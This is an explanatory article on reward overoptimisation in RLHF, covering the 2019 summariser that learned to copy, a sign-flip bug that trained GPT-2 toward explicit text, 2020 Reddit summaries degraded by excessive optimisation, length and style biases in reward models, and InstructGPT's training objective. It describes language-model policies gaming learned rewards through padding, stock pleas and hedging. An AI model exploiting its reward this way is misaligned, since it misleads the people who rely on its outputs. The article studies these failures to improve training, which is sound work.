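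Lazy rating may not explain all of this, because some of the human summaries were poor. The Reddit ones are whatever the poster typed, and one summary of a long post about a musician reads "Emma music gud yes very love magic". News articles usually put the main facts first, so their opening sentences often make a decent summary. When Stiennon and colleagues repeated the comparison on news articles a year later with raters they had trained more carefully, the raters still preferred lead-3 to the human summaries. The researchers checked the ratings themselves and generally agreed. On TL;DR, the Reddit dataset, however, simple copying did poorly with the new raters. The evidence that the 2019 raters were using a shortcut is therefore strongest for the Reddit posts, where they also favoured copying most.

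Collecting labels online could not have fixed this. Fresh labels keep the reward model's predictions close to what raters choose, and these raters chose copies. The online policy may have beaten the offline one partly because it had learned this preference more thoroughly. The Atari agents that learned to please raters by hitting the ball had the same problem, but there the game score revealed the mistake. For the summaries, the evidence came from researchers who read them and disagreed with the raters they had hired.

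Ziegler and colleagues also blame the question they asked raters. A rater often had to choose among four summaries that each had a different fault, such as an invented detail, a missing point or a clumsy sentence. Careful people could weigh those faults differently, which made honest raters inconsistent and careless ones hard to spot. The researchers suggest asking raters to describe what is wrong with a summary, or to correct it. Two raters who disagree about which fault is worst may still agree that both faults are real.

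### The overnight bug

In another run, the raters' judgements were clear, but the researchers had introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward while reorganising the code. Ziegler and colleagues explain that a reversed reward normally leads to gibberish, but this bug also reversed the KL penalty.

The signs are easier to follow written out. Let r be the reward model's score and D the log ratio that measures drift from the reference model. There are three cases:

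- r − βD is the intended reward. The policy gains by pleasing raters and loses by drifting.
- −r + βD is the intended reward with its overall sign flipped. The policy now gains by drifting, and since nearly all possible strings of tokens are nonsense, it will soon write nonsense.
- −r − βD is the result if the penalty's sign then flips a second time. The policy loses by drifting, as it should, but gains by producing what raters like least.

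OpenAI never published the faulty code, so the double flip is a reconstruction. *The true story of how GPT-2 became maximally lewd*, Writer's script for a Rational Animations video, suggests that the inverted code affected both the penalty and the total. This matches the outcome that Ziegler and colleagues describe, a policy that sought negative sentiment while staying close to natural language. If each term had changed sign only once, the policy would have optimised the second reward on the list and written gibberish.

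A single flip would have wasted a night's computing and produced obviously broken text. But the penalty meant to keep outputs coherent was working normally, so training moved GPT-2 towards fluent prose with the lowest possible scores.

Ziegler and colleagues had told the raters to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive text as strongly negative, and never to choose it even if its mood was cheerful. Because the bug trained the policy to produce text the raters would rate lowest, it quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, however innocent the excerpt it had to continue.

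More feedback may have made this worse. If the reward model was still receiving labels, each explicit passage that raters rejected made the model better at recognising such passages, and the faulty code rewarded them more reliably. Writer describes the night this way. The paper does not state that the run was online, but its proposed remedy makes sense only if raters were seeing the outputs.

The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished. They suggest letting any rater halt a training run that is going wrong, much as workers in Toyota's factories can pull the Andon cord to stop the assembly line. In the ordinary procedure, a rater who sees four obscene continuations still has to pick the best one and cannot report that something is wrong with all of them. The reward model learns only that the chosen continuation was better than the other three.

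A cord like this would catch failures that raters can recognise, but it would not have caught the copied summaries, because the raters were happy with them.

### Why the researchers gave up continuous labelling

Ziegler and colleagues still thought online labels were necessary for the best summaries, but found them very hard to work with. Label collection, reward model training and policy training had to run at the same time, so a bug in any one stopped the whole system. They often had to switch back to offline runs for a while to debug it.

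The effect on the labels was more serious. According to OpenAI, labels typically had to come back within about 30 minutes of the policy producing an output. Scale AI had little time to check them, and by the time it identified a poor rater, the reward model could already have been trained on some of that person's choices. The researchers often noticed a drop in quality only after a run had ended, sometimes long after. They blame this arrangement for their failure to detect and penalise the preference for copying.

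Online collection also weakened the main check on raters. Scale AI mixed in test questions whose answers trusted raters had already agreed on, and removed freelancers who did badly on them. All the test questions used outputs from the original GPT-2, so they looked just like the real questions at the start of a run but became easier to spot as the policy changed. A rater could then have answered the test questions carefully and rushed through the rest, though the researchers do not report that anyone did.

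Even the offline runs used labels collected under this time pressure, because the researchers had assumed that online collection would be essential. The comparison between the two methods therefore leaves out the time to check labels properly, which may be the main benefit of working offline.

For later work, the researchers planned to collect labels in batches. Raters label a large set of outputs from the original model, and engineers train the reward model on those labels, freeze it, and train the policy against it. Raters then label a new set of outputs from the trained policy, and the cycle repeats. In each round, the engineers can retrain the reward model from scratch on all the labels, since human data is expensive and there will never be much of it. They can also work on one part of the system at a time. Jiwei Li and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2016 while working on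 a simple dialogue task, after finding in simulation that online and batched training performed about equally well.

Stiennon and colleagues switched to collecting labels in batches the following year and supervised their raters much more closely. Batches give people time to check the labels, but the reward model stays frozen for a whole round of training. If the policy starts exploiting an error in the reward model early in the round, it can continue until the next labels arrive.

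## Reddit summaries, 2020: human ratings fall while the reward rises

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues, including several of the researchers behind the copying summariser of 2019, returned to summarising Reddit posts. They used larger models in the style of GPT-3, with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters, and first trained them to imitate the posters' own summaries. They also redesigned how they collected human judgements. Raters usually preferred the resulting summaries to the ones the posters had written. The researchers then trained other policies much harder against one of their reward models to see when the summaries would start to get worse.

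### Batches of labels and closer contact with raters

Raters labelled summaries in batches that Ziegler and colleagues had planned, and the released dataset contains 64,832 comparisons. The reward model stayed fixed while each policy trained.

According to OpenAI's blog post on the project, *learning to summarize with human feedback*, the company hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour rather than by the summary. This gave them less reason to rush, which OpenAI had blamed for earlier raters' preference for copied sentences. New raters went through paid training, where the researchers showed them which summary they had chosen in some pairs and explained why. Before comparing two summaries, a rater read them without the post and wrote down what each seemed to mean. This exposed ambiguities that are easy to miss after reading the post. The researchers also answered questions in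 a chat room, discussed disagreements on video calls and dismissed the weakest raters.

On pairs of summaries from the smaller supervised model, raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Chance would give 50%. Across all the training data, Stiennon and colleagues put agreement between raters and researchers at 73%, and agreement among raters at 72%. In 2019, raters had agreed with each other more than with the researchers, which suggested that they shared a shortcut, but there was no sign of this in 2020. When researchers discussed comparisons, they agreed about 95% of the time, so much of the disagreement probably came from details that one person had missed.

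A majority vote of three raters agreed with the researchers more often than a single rater did. The team still usually collected one label per pair of summaries, because that let them label more pairs for the same effort. Leaving out the less reliable raters' labels did not improve the reward model.

### Better than the posters' own summaries

Raters preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter policy's summaries to the posters' own 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a model ten times as large that had only learned to imitate the posters, and about 70% for the 6.7-billion-parameter policy.

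The 2020 policy copied slightly less than the supervised model of the same size. About 46% of the adjacent word pairs in its summaries matched the post in the same order, compared with 49%. Better-trained raters may have helped reduce copying, but starting from supervised fine-tuning may have helped too, since the 2019 policies that started that way copied much less than those that did not.

The posters' summaries are fairly easy to beat. Stiennon and colleagues also could not afford to test an obvious alternative, which was to have raters spend those thousands of hours writing good summaries for a model to imitate. Still, the basic result seems to hold up. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the procedure from scratch with another family of language models and again found that the gains grew with model size.

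These policies succeeded even though each trained against a fixed reward model, whereas agents in the Atari ablations did badly if all their labels came before training. This may be because the policies started out as competent summarisers, while an untrained Atari agent plays at random. With β = 0.05, the two final policies also finished only 18 and 14 nats from where they began, and the reward model had already learned from raters' judgements of earlier policies.

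### One fixed reward model, pushed too far

For the main experiment on overoptimisation, Stiennon and colleagues trained several policies with KL penalties of different strengths. All were trained against an earlier reward model, which had 1.3 billion parameters and had been trained on about three-quarters as many labels as the final one. Raters then compared each policy's summaries with the human-written ones.

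Such a reward model predicts how often raters will prefer one summary to another, and raters can test these predictions by comparing summaries. Human-written summaries score 0 on average, so if a policy's summaries typically score 2, raters should prefer them to typical human-written ones about 88% of the time.

With light optimisation, raters liked the summaries more, as predicted. With weaker penalties, the predicted win rate kept rising while the actual win rate lagged behind and then fell. Eventually the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with human preferences. OpenAI reports that the best summaries had roughly the same predicted reward as the 99th percentile of human-written ones. One would expect the reward model to start failing at about that point, because very few of the human summaries in the data scored higher.

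Lowering the penalty coefficient β lets the policy drift much further from the supervised model. In three of the runs against this reward model, β values of 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05 produced policies with divergences of 3.8, 9.4 and 19 nats, so halving β multiplied the divergence by five. The policy whose summaries the researchers printed as a warning had reached 250 nats. For a summary of 48 tokens, the longest allowed, that is more than 5 nats per token, so the policy typically gave each token it wrote about 180 times the probability the supervised model would have.

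The reward model had not been trained on anything like this. Its training data included summaries from a few policies optimised against earlier reward models, but none of those policies had moved more than about 3 nats from its starting point.

### What the over-optimised summaries look like

One post that OpenAI prints in full is from a 28-year-old man in San Jose who already does flips off bridges and on his snowboard, and wants to know whether he is too old to take up gymnastics. In one policy's summary, he asks whether it is too late for him "given I live in San Jose CA", which is clumsy but recognisable. In the over-optimised policy's summary, a "28yo dude stubbornly postponees" the hobby for logistical reasons and wants to change a "dumbass" policy, although the post mentions neither logistics nor a policy.

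The paper includes eight of these summaries, and they follow much the same template. Someone does something, usually "stubbornly", and three question marks follow. The behaviour is described as "negatively effecting" something, with a misspelt "thoughtwise" added, and the writer begs for help, often with the words "pls halp". The template is used for a post about a landlord who won't repair a fridge and for one about a girlfriend who still talks to her ex.

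Stiennon and colleagues note that the summaries still convey the rough gist of each post. In 2019, GPT-2 had produced the same string of gibberish whatever the prompt. This policy still had to mention the fridge to score well, so the reward model had evidently learned something about content, and the policy exploited the parts it had learned badly.

The researchers don't explain where the stock phrases came from, but their tests of the final reward models suggest a reason for the pleas for help. They added "What should I do?" to the end of human-written summaries from a forum for embarrassing stories, where people are not asking for advice. The 1.3-billion-parameter reward model scored the worse, altered version higher about two-thirds of the time. Around two-thirds of the posts in the dataset concern relationships, and many of those do ask for advice, so the model had probably learned to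 score summaries higher when they included a plea for help.

A larger reward model made this mistake only about a quarter of the time. But it did worse on a different test, scoring a post's title written twice above the title written once in 42% of cases, compared with 15% for the smaller model.

The curve comes from one small reward model and one task, so quality may peak at a quite different point elsewhere. Two years later, researchers fitted a general formula to such curves. The 2020 curve also doesn't show how far another batch of labels would move the peak. Nearly a fifth of the final reward model's comparisons included a summary from a policy trained against the earlier reward model, which let raters judge, in batches, what the policy had learned to produce. But Stiennon and colleagues don't report a similar series of policies trained increasingly hard against the final reward model.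 They kept the final policies a modest distance from the model they started from, and raters liked the results.

### ROUGE as a rival target

Rewards that are not learned can also fail when optimised. The researchers optimised ROUGE, a word-overlap score, by best-of-n sampling, which needs no training. A model writes n summaries and a program keeps the one with the highest score. The KL divergence of this procedure from the original model is log n − (n − 1)/n, so even the largest n they tried, 2,048, gives only 6.6 nats.

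Raters' preference peaked sooner, and at a substantially lower level, when the program selected summaries by ROUGE than when it used any of three reward models. This is a strong result for the reward models, since ROUGE is calculated from a human-written summary of the same post and the reward models did not use one.

Comparing best-of-n with PPO also shows that KL divergence is an imperfect gauge of overoptimisation. Raters judged summaries from the two methods about equally good at the same average reward, but the PPO policies had a larger KL divergence from the supervised model. Some of that extra divergence apparently neither helped nor harmed the summaries. A KL limit that suits one method may therefore be far too loose or too tight for another.

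### Edits that made a summary shorter

Picking the longer summary is an even simpler measure than ROUGE, and it matched raters' choices equally often, 57% of the time, on pairs from the 6.7-billion-parameter supervised model. Longer summaries can cover more of the post, and OpenAI says its policies came to write summaries of the maximum length because raters tended to prefer longer ones. When the researchers statistically corrected for length, the larger policy's win rate against human-written summaries fell from 70% to 65%.

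Raters somewhat preferred longer summaries, and the reward model learned this preference too strongly. Stiennon and colleagues asked raters to improve summaries with small edits, then asked different raters to choose between the original and edited versions without knowing which was which. When the edit made the summary shorter, people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, while the larger reward model gave it the higher score only 62.6% of the time. (The full breakdown in the appendix has slightly different figures, 76.2% and 66.0%.) When the edit made the summary longer, the two rates were almost equal, at about 89%.

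The 48-token limit kept this error from doing much damage. Most chatbots have far more room.

### A reward for length alone

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of RLHF's apparent improvement in longer answers is due to length. They used a 7-billion-parameter language model and three preference datasets. WebGPT contains people's choices between answers to general questions, Stack contains technical answers ranked by upvotes, and RLCD contains conversations in which a language model was prompted to produce the better and worse replies.

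First they grouped outputs by length, in bands of 20 tokens, and measured how much the reward rose within each band. If training had improved answers in ways other than length, the reward should have risen even among answers of similar length. On WebGPT, the reward barely rose within the bands.

The researchers then replaced the learned reward model with the formula 1 − |length/L − 1|, which is highest when an answer's length equals a target L, and trained a policy on it. The win rates in the table are against the supervised model that both policies started from.

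| Preferences | Average tokens before and after standard RLHF | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate with learned reward | Win rate with length reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

A formula that does not use the question as an input did about as well as a reward model trained on tens of thousands of preferences. However, the judges were language models simulating human raters, and Singhal and colleagues warn that these models may also favour long answers.

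That can't be the whole explanation. On WebGPT, the policy trained on the length formula averaged only 118 tokens and won 56% of the time, while the longest of eight answers from the supervised model averaged 141 tokens and won 48%. Without the KL penalty, the length-trained policy averaged 167 tokens and its win rate fell to 53%. The researchers suspect that the penalty prevents padding such as repetition, so the policy learns to be more descriptive. If so, the length reward did improve the answers somewhat, and the learned reward model added little beyond that.

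The bias towards longer answers was much stronger in the reward models than in the preferences behind them. On WebGPT, people had chosen the longer answer 55.7% of the time, but across sets of eight answers to the same question, the reward model's scores had an average correlation of 0.72 with length. The model had trouble learning from most comparisons and gave both answers nearly the same score. In the comparisons it predicted confidently, people had tended to prefer the longer answer, and when a confident prediction was wrong, the model had nearly always scored the longer answer higher.

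Singhal and colleagues balanced the data so that longer and shorter answers won equally often. On Stack, the new policy wrote shorter answers that beat the standard policy's 57% of the time. On WebGPT, balancing removed the correlation with length, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, so it could predict little without length. Changes to the reinforcement learning stage, such as a stronger KL penalty, shortened the answers, but the reward model still scored longer ones higher.

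### Length and style in newer reward models

Developers have since worked on this bias, and it has weakened in some reward models. *PIKA* (2025), which introduces a synthetic dataset for training chatbots, reports that the longest of five answers scored highest for 30.8% of 5,000 prompts, and that the correlation between length and score was 0.31. It concludes that length is not the dominant factor, which seems fair. But random choice would pick the longest answer only 20% of the time, so some preference for length remains.

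Some newer reward models are biased against long answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school maths problems, where an answer can be padded without becoming wrong. For each problem they prepared a wrong answer and two correct ones, of about 171 and 477 words. An older model was no better than chance at telling the short correct answer from the wrong one, but it usually scored the long correct answer higher than the wrong one. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, were more likely to score the wrong answer above the long correct answer than above the short one.

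Fein and colleagues reduced both errors without retraining. They found the direction in the network's internal activations that separates padded answers from concise ones, and removed that component before the network calculated its score. For the older model, this cut the correlation between length and reward from 0.61 to 0.07 on a separate benchmark. The practical benefit was small in maths, where average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8% when the reward models picked the best of 64 answers.

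Surface features other than length can also raise a score, including paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text (*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, 2026). *BiasReducer* (2026) tests whether reward models can ignore such features, using pairs in which people rejected an answer that was at least 1.3 times as long as the other and had at least as much formatting. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) examined conversations labelled for the AI company Anthropic and found that features such as length had weak effects individually but influenced the learned preferences in combination. The features may therefore be hard to deal with one at a time.

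Confident wording also affects reward models' scores. When Fein and colleagues tested reward models on correct answers that opened with an admission of uncertainty, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. Removing a single direction from the models' activations helped here too.

It did not work for a subtler bias, in which a reward model's scores depend on how closely a text resembles the writing of a particular language model. The correlations were weak, about 0.1 on average, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models. The researchers think the cause may be that widely used preference datasets contain a lot of text from the same few model families. A policy that already writes in the favoured style could receive a higher reward without giving better answers.

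## InstructGPT, 2022: human data and limits on drift

In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues applied the procedure used for Reddit summaries to almost anything a customer might ask GPT-3 to do, from brainstorming about a career to explaining code. They trained the resulting models, called InstructGPT, in sizes of 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters.

The requests InstructGPT had to handle were too varied for raters to judge every answer by a single standard, the way they can check a summary against its post. Comparisons can also cover only a tiny part of what the policy may have to write. The researchers collected example answers and rankings from people, and set two limits on how far training could change the model.

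### What people supplied at each step

Most of the prompts came from customers who had tried an earlier InstructGPT model in the Playground, OpenAI's web page for experimenting with its models. Customers rarely wrote instructions for GPT-3, so the researchers had asked raters to invent some to train that earlier model. About 46% of the customers' prompts asked for new text, such as a story or an advertisement. Only about 18% asked for classification or question answering, the tasks that academic tests usually measure.

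About 40 contractors, hired through Upwork and Scale AI, wrote the example answers and ranked outputs.

| Step | Training prompts | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 12,725, of which raters wrote 11,295 | An example answer to each prompt |
| Reward model | 33,207, of which raters wrote 6,623 | A ranking of four to nine outputs for each prompt |
| PPO | 31,144, all from customers | Nothing |

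Training on example answers, or demonstrations, gets the policy to start out writing roughly sensible text. When the researchers gave GPT-3 a recipe for stuffed zucchini and asked for a shopping list, it continued the recipe with a baking time. A policy that started from GPT-3 would seldom write a list, so the reward model would have few good answers to reward. The demonstrations are mostly short, averaging 38 tokens for the prompts that raters wrote. They are also less varied than their total number suggests, because the researchers made several training examples from some of the instructions.

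Comparisons define the goal more precisely than demonstrations, because a demonstration shows one acceptable answer, while a ranking shows which of the model's own answers people prefer. Raters first scored each output from 1 to 7 and answered questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice. They then ranked the outputs, with ties allowed.

In the PPO step, the policy generated 256,000 outputs, about eight for each prompt, and the reward model scored all of them. Most of the human comparisons involved outputs from supervised models, and only some involved outputs from PPO policies. Raters could have labelled the policy's outputs in batches after the PPO step, as in 2020.

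### Up to 36 comparisons from one ranking

Ranking K outputs gives K(K − 1)/2 pairs, which is 6 pairs for four outputs and 36 for nine. The 33,207 prompts therefore produced at least 199,000 pairs before the researchers dropped any ties.

The pairs from one ranking overlap a great deal, though. Nine outputs can be put in 362,880 orders, so a complete ranking carries about as much information as 18 independent yes-or-no answers, even though it yields 36 pairs. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, learning peculiarities of the training examples that did not carry over to new ones. Each of the nine outputs appears in eight pairs, so training on shuffled pairs may adjust the network to the same text eight times.

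The researchers instead kept all the pairs from one ranking together in a single training step. The loss for a prompt x is

loss = −[2 / K(K − 1)] × Σ log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected)), summed over all pairs in the ranking.

This is the usual loss for comparisons, averaged over the pairs, so a ranking of nine outputs counts no more than a ranking of four. The network calculates each output's score once and uses it in every pair that includes that output. Keeping the pairs from each ranking together saved a lot of computing and made the reward model much better at predicting raters' choices on new prompts.

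### Why the reward model had 6 billion parameters

Policies of all three sizes trained against the same 6-billion-parameter reward model. A reward model with 175 billion parameters could reach a lower loss on held-out comparisons, but its training was less stable.

That instability mattered because PPO uses another network, the value function, to estimate what reward an unfinished output will eventually get. Training makes an output more likely if it does better than this estimate. The value function started as a copy of the reward model, so an unstable reward model made a poor starting point. Running two extra networks of 175 billion parameters would also have greatly increased the compute PPO needed. In preliminary experiments, the smaller reward model produced equally strong policies.

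The researchers also used the reward model to choose among supervised models. Its scores predicted human preferences better than loss on held-out data did. To make GPT-3 a stronger baseline, two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for the opening text that would best get it to follow instructions, and the team used the text that led to the highest reward scores.

### The full objective

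The researchers trained the final policy to maximise

objective = E[r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x))] + γ E[log π(z)].

They called the method PPO-ptx, and plain PPO is the same method with γ = 0. E means an average. The first average is over customers' prompts x and the policy's own answers y, and the second is over passages z from the text on which GPT-3 was pretrained. The terms are as follows:

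- r(x, y) is the reward model's score. The researchers shifted the scores so that the raters' demonstrations averaged 0.
- β log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)) is the KL penalty, with β = 0.02. It limits drift from the reference model ρ, which is the supervised model from which the policy started.
- γ log π(z), with γ = 27.8, rewards the policy for still giving high probability to ordinary text. It limits the loss of skills that GPT-3 had learned in pretraining.

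InstructGPT's KL penalty is weak compared with those in earlier cases. One extra point of reward, enough to make raters prefer an answer 73% of the time, offsets the penalty for 50 nats of drift. The final summarisation policies of 2020 had drifted only 14 and 18 nats, although their outputs were at most 48 tokens long and InstructGPT's could reach about 1,000.

Without the pretraining term, the formula for the best policy would multiply an answer's weight by exp(50) for each extra point of reward. A policy at that optimum would write almost only its highest-scoring answers, including any that the reward model scored far too high. The length of the training run was therefore probably also an important limit on drift. In later experiments with simulated raters, a KL penalty acted much like stopping early.

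In the last term, the average of log π(z) equals −KL(p, π) plus a constant that does not depend on the policy, where p is the distribution of pretraining text. Raising this average therefore brings the policy closer to the pretraining text, but the KL divergence has its arguments in the opposite order from the KL penalty. Because of this order, the pretraining term becomes strongly negative when the policy gives very little probability to something that people wrote.

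### The alignment tax

The researchers added the pretraining term after policies trained with plain PPO did worse than GPT-3 on several academic tests. They called this loss of performance an "alignment tax" because it results from training the model to do what people want. If the loss is large, developers have a reason to skip that training and use the more capable model.

The table shows results for the 175-billion-parameter models when the prompt included a few solved examples. Higher scores are better, and each test has its own scale.

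| Test | GPT-3 | Supervised fine-tuning | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (reading comprehension) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reading with arithmetic) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

The pretraining updates recovered most of the performance PPO had lost, and the resulting model, PPO-ptx, scored higher than GPT-3 on HellaSwag. The updates were less successful when the prompt contained no solved examples. In that setting, GPT-3 scored 27.5 on DROP, the supervised model 15.8 and PPO-ptx 15.2, so most of the loss probably comes from imitating the demonstrations rather than from optimising the reward.

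A stronger KL penalty worked less well than the pretraining term, though it would have been simpler. Ouyang and colleagues tested this on the 1.3-billion-parameter model by removing the pretraining term and raising β as high as 2, a hundred times its normal value. They penalised divergence from the original GPT model, whose skills they wanted to keep. Performance on DROP and SQuADv2 still did not fully recover, and the average reward on held-out prompts fell considerably. With the pretraining term, setting γ to 20 or more restored performance on both tests with a much smaller drop in reward.

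The difference is probably because the two terms apply to different text. The KL penalty compares the policy with the reference model only on answers to customers' prompts. Few of those prompts resemble an academic reading test, so the policy can get worse at such tests without increasing the penalty much. The pretraining data covers a far wider range of text. The purpose of the training is to improve the policy's answers to customers, and a larger β mainly prevents that improvement.

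The pretraining updates also have drawbacks. The researchers used eight pretraining examples for every output the policy generated, which doubled the training time. When they trained the smallest model for twice as long as usual, its scores on DROP and SQuADv2 started above GPT-3's but eventually fell slightly below them. The updates can also preserve undesirable behaviour, because the pretraining text contains toxic passages.

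### What raters thought of the result

Testing a policy on new prompts exposes overfitting but not necessarily overoptimisation. *Lecture 9* of Lambert's RLHF Book course explains that an overfitted model does badly on held-out data, whereas in overoptimisation the reward can rise even on that data while users become less satisfied.

The researchers asked raters to compare answers to prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. Raters preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples of instructions and answers. They also preferred it to a supervised model of the same size 73% of the time, so the comparisons and reinforcement learning added a good deal to what the model had learned by imitation.

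The evaluation prompts could have unfairly favoured InstructGPT, since customers had written them for an earlier version of it. When the researchers repeated the evaluation with prompts written for GPT-3, the results were similar.

On tasks such as summarisation, where an answer should use only the text supplied, 21% of InstructGPT's outputs contained made-up information, compared with 41% for GPT-3. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. However, the smallest PPO-ptx model did slightly worse than the GPT-3 model of the same size.

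InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful text, but had no advantage without that instruction. It was more toxic than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for biased and offensive text. It did not improve significantly on GPT-3 in two tests of social bias, which measure whether a model assigns a higher probability to one of two contrasting sentences.

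When a user asked InstructGPT how to steal from a grocery store, it offered several suggestions, as one would expect from a model that has learned to follow instructions. During training, the researchers told raters to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness, and they reversed these priorities for the final evaluation. A reward model trained on the original priorities would tend to score such an answer highly, so a better-behaved policy would have required different instructions to raters, not just a stricter limit on drift.

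The same contractors ranked outputs for training and judged the final models, a practice that Ziegler and colleagues had called perilous. Ouyang and colleagues partly addressed this by also hiring raters who had supplied no training data. These raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original ones did. The researchers also divided the original raters into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The reward models predicted the choices of raters in their training groups 72.4% of the time and those of raters in the remaining group 69.6% of the time. InstructGPT had therefore learned more than the quirks of individual raters, though the new raters came through the same companies and may have shared many of the original raters' tastes.

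### Limiting optimisation without correcting the reward

Despite these results, an experiment by Ouyang and colleagues makes it unlikely that combining demonstrations, rankings and limits on drift solved overoptimisation, and they do not claim that it did. They trained PPO-ptx policies with different values of β and had people rate the answers. Ratings were best when β was about 0.01 to 0.02, and poor when it was 0 or 2.

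A poor result at β = 2 is easy to explain, because such a strong penalty leaves the policy little room to improve. At β = 0, the policy still had the pretraining updates and the same number of training steps, but without the KL penalty people disliked its answers. Most likely, the reward model still gave high scores to some bad answers that the penalty had kept the policy from producing. If so, the final policy did well because it avoided the reward model's worst errors, which a policy trained harder against the same model could still exploit.

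Fresh comparisons could have corrected some of the reward model's errors. But raters had seen relatively few outputs from PPO policies, so the reward model had little data on what those policies did wrong. Anthropic and Meta later relied much more on this kind of correction, collecting new labels about every week.

Some of the errors are visible in the final model. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed the factors involved, although the pumpkin would almost certainly be destroyed. The researchers had told raters to reward humility about uncertain facts, and they suspect that the reward model learned to favour hedging in general. In the 2020 experiments, the reward model had similarly exaggerated raters' preference for longer summaries.

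InstructGPT also tended to accept false premises. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories, including that a sock might help the brain come out of its meditative state. The researchers think this happened because few training prompts contained a false premise. They suggest having people search for prompts that the model handles badly, label its responses, and add those labels to the data, which would correct the reward where the policy goes wrong.

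ChatGPT showed similar faults at the end of 2022. OpenAI (2022) described it as a "sibling" of InstructGPT, trained by the same methods with slight differences in data collection. Trainers ranked replies from conversations with the chatbot, and OpenAI repeated the process several times, so more of the feedback probably concerned the model's current behaviour. ChatGPT was still often too wordy and overused certain phrases. OpenAI blamed trainers' preference for longer answers that looked more comprehensive and "well-known over-optimization issues".

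More feedback would not necessarily remove that wordiness. If trainers prefer long answers that only look thorough, their new rankings will favour those answers too. But if trainers only mildly prefer long answers and the reward model overstates that preference, having them compare its highest-scoring long answers with shorter ones can help.

Customers' experience with the first InstructGPT models is weaker evidence about RLHF than it may seem. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) announced that InstructGPT had become the default in its API, the service through which developers use its models. A footnote added that the deployed versions were trained on the same human data with a "similar but slightly different" method. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, later reported that two of these models, text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002,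 had not been trained with RLHF. The post's author had attributed the odd, repetitive behaviour of text-davinci-002 to RLHF for months, and none of the dozens of people they discussed it with had objected.

OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate human demonstrations and model outputs that raters had scored 7 out of 7. A person approves each example before the model learns from it, and the model never tries to raise a learned score. According to Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?*, the next version, text-davinci-003, was trained using PPO against a reward model. The long use of the earlier versions therefore shows that human data could make a useful product, but gives little evidence of how well a policy holds up when it is optimised against a reward model. The post also quotes Jan Leike, one of the project's leaders, as saying that most of the highly rated outputs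 came from previously trained models. If some of those models had been through RLHF, text-davinci-002 could have picked up their habits by imitation.

### Whose preferences the model learned

Even a reward model that predicted its raters perfectly would represent only those raters' preferences. Ouyang and colleagues write that they aligned InstructGPT with the preferences of a particular group of people, doing paid work under particular instructions, not with human values in general.

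OpenAI surveyed the contractors and received 19 replies. About three-quarters of the respondents were under 35, and none was 65 or older. Filipinos and Bangladeshis each made up 22% of respondents, and Americans 17%. The contractors mostly spoke English, and over 96% of the training data was in English. OpenAI had chosen them partly for their ability to recognise text that might offend different groups, so they were not a random sample even of the available contractors.

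The researchers' own preferences also influenced the model, because the researchers wrote the raters' instructions and answered their questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. The preference for hedging is one example of how an instruction can affect a model's behaviour.

OpenAI's customers contributed by choosing what to ask the model. For most of the project, OpenAI selected them from a waiting list that had begun with its own employees, which biased the group towards people in those employees' networks. A business customer may also want something that its users do not, such as a chatbot that keeps people on a website for as long as possible. Raters usually could not tell where an answer would appear or who would read it, so they had to guess what the person who wrote the prompt wanted.

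To save money, the researchers had only one rater label most comparisons. Raters often disagreed, and having one label per comparison makes it hard to tell whether a disputed choice reflects carelessness or a real difference in values. The reward model averages over both. OpenAI acknowledges that the average may be the wrong target, such as when a text affects a minority group whose own preferences should count for more.

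Ouyang and colleagues suggest training models that can adapt to the preferences of different groups. They add that someone would still have to decide which groups to include, and that no model can satisfy everyone. A KL penalty or a larger reward model would not help, because the disagreement is among people, not between people and the reward model.

### What recipes of 2025 and 2026 have kept

Later developers kept the stages but changed much of what happens in them. *WildTrace* (2026) describes the typical recipe as supervised fine-tuning, then direct preference optimisation (DPO), then reinforcement learning.

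DPO uses comparisons to train the policy directly. It relies on the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, which one can rearrange to express an answer's reward in terms of the policy's own probabilities:

r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

In a comparison between two answers to the same prompt, the term with Z(x) cancels. Putting the rest into the usual loss for comparisons gives

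loss = −log σ(β log[π(preferred|x) / ρ(preferred|x)] − β log[π(rejected|x) / ρ(rejected|x)]).

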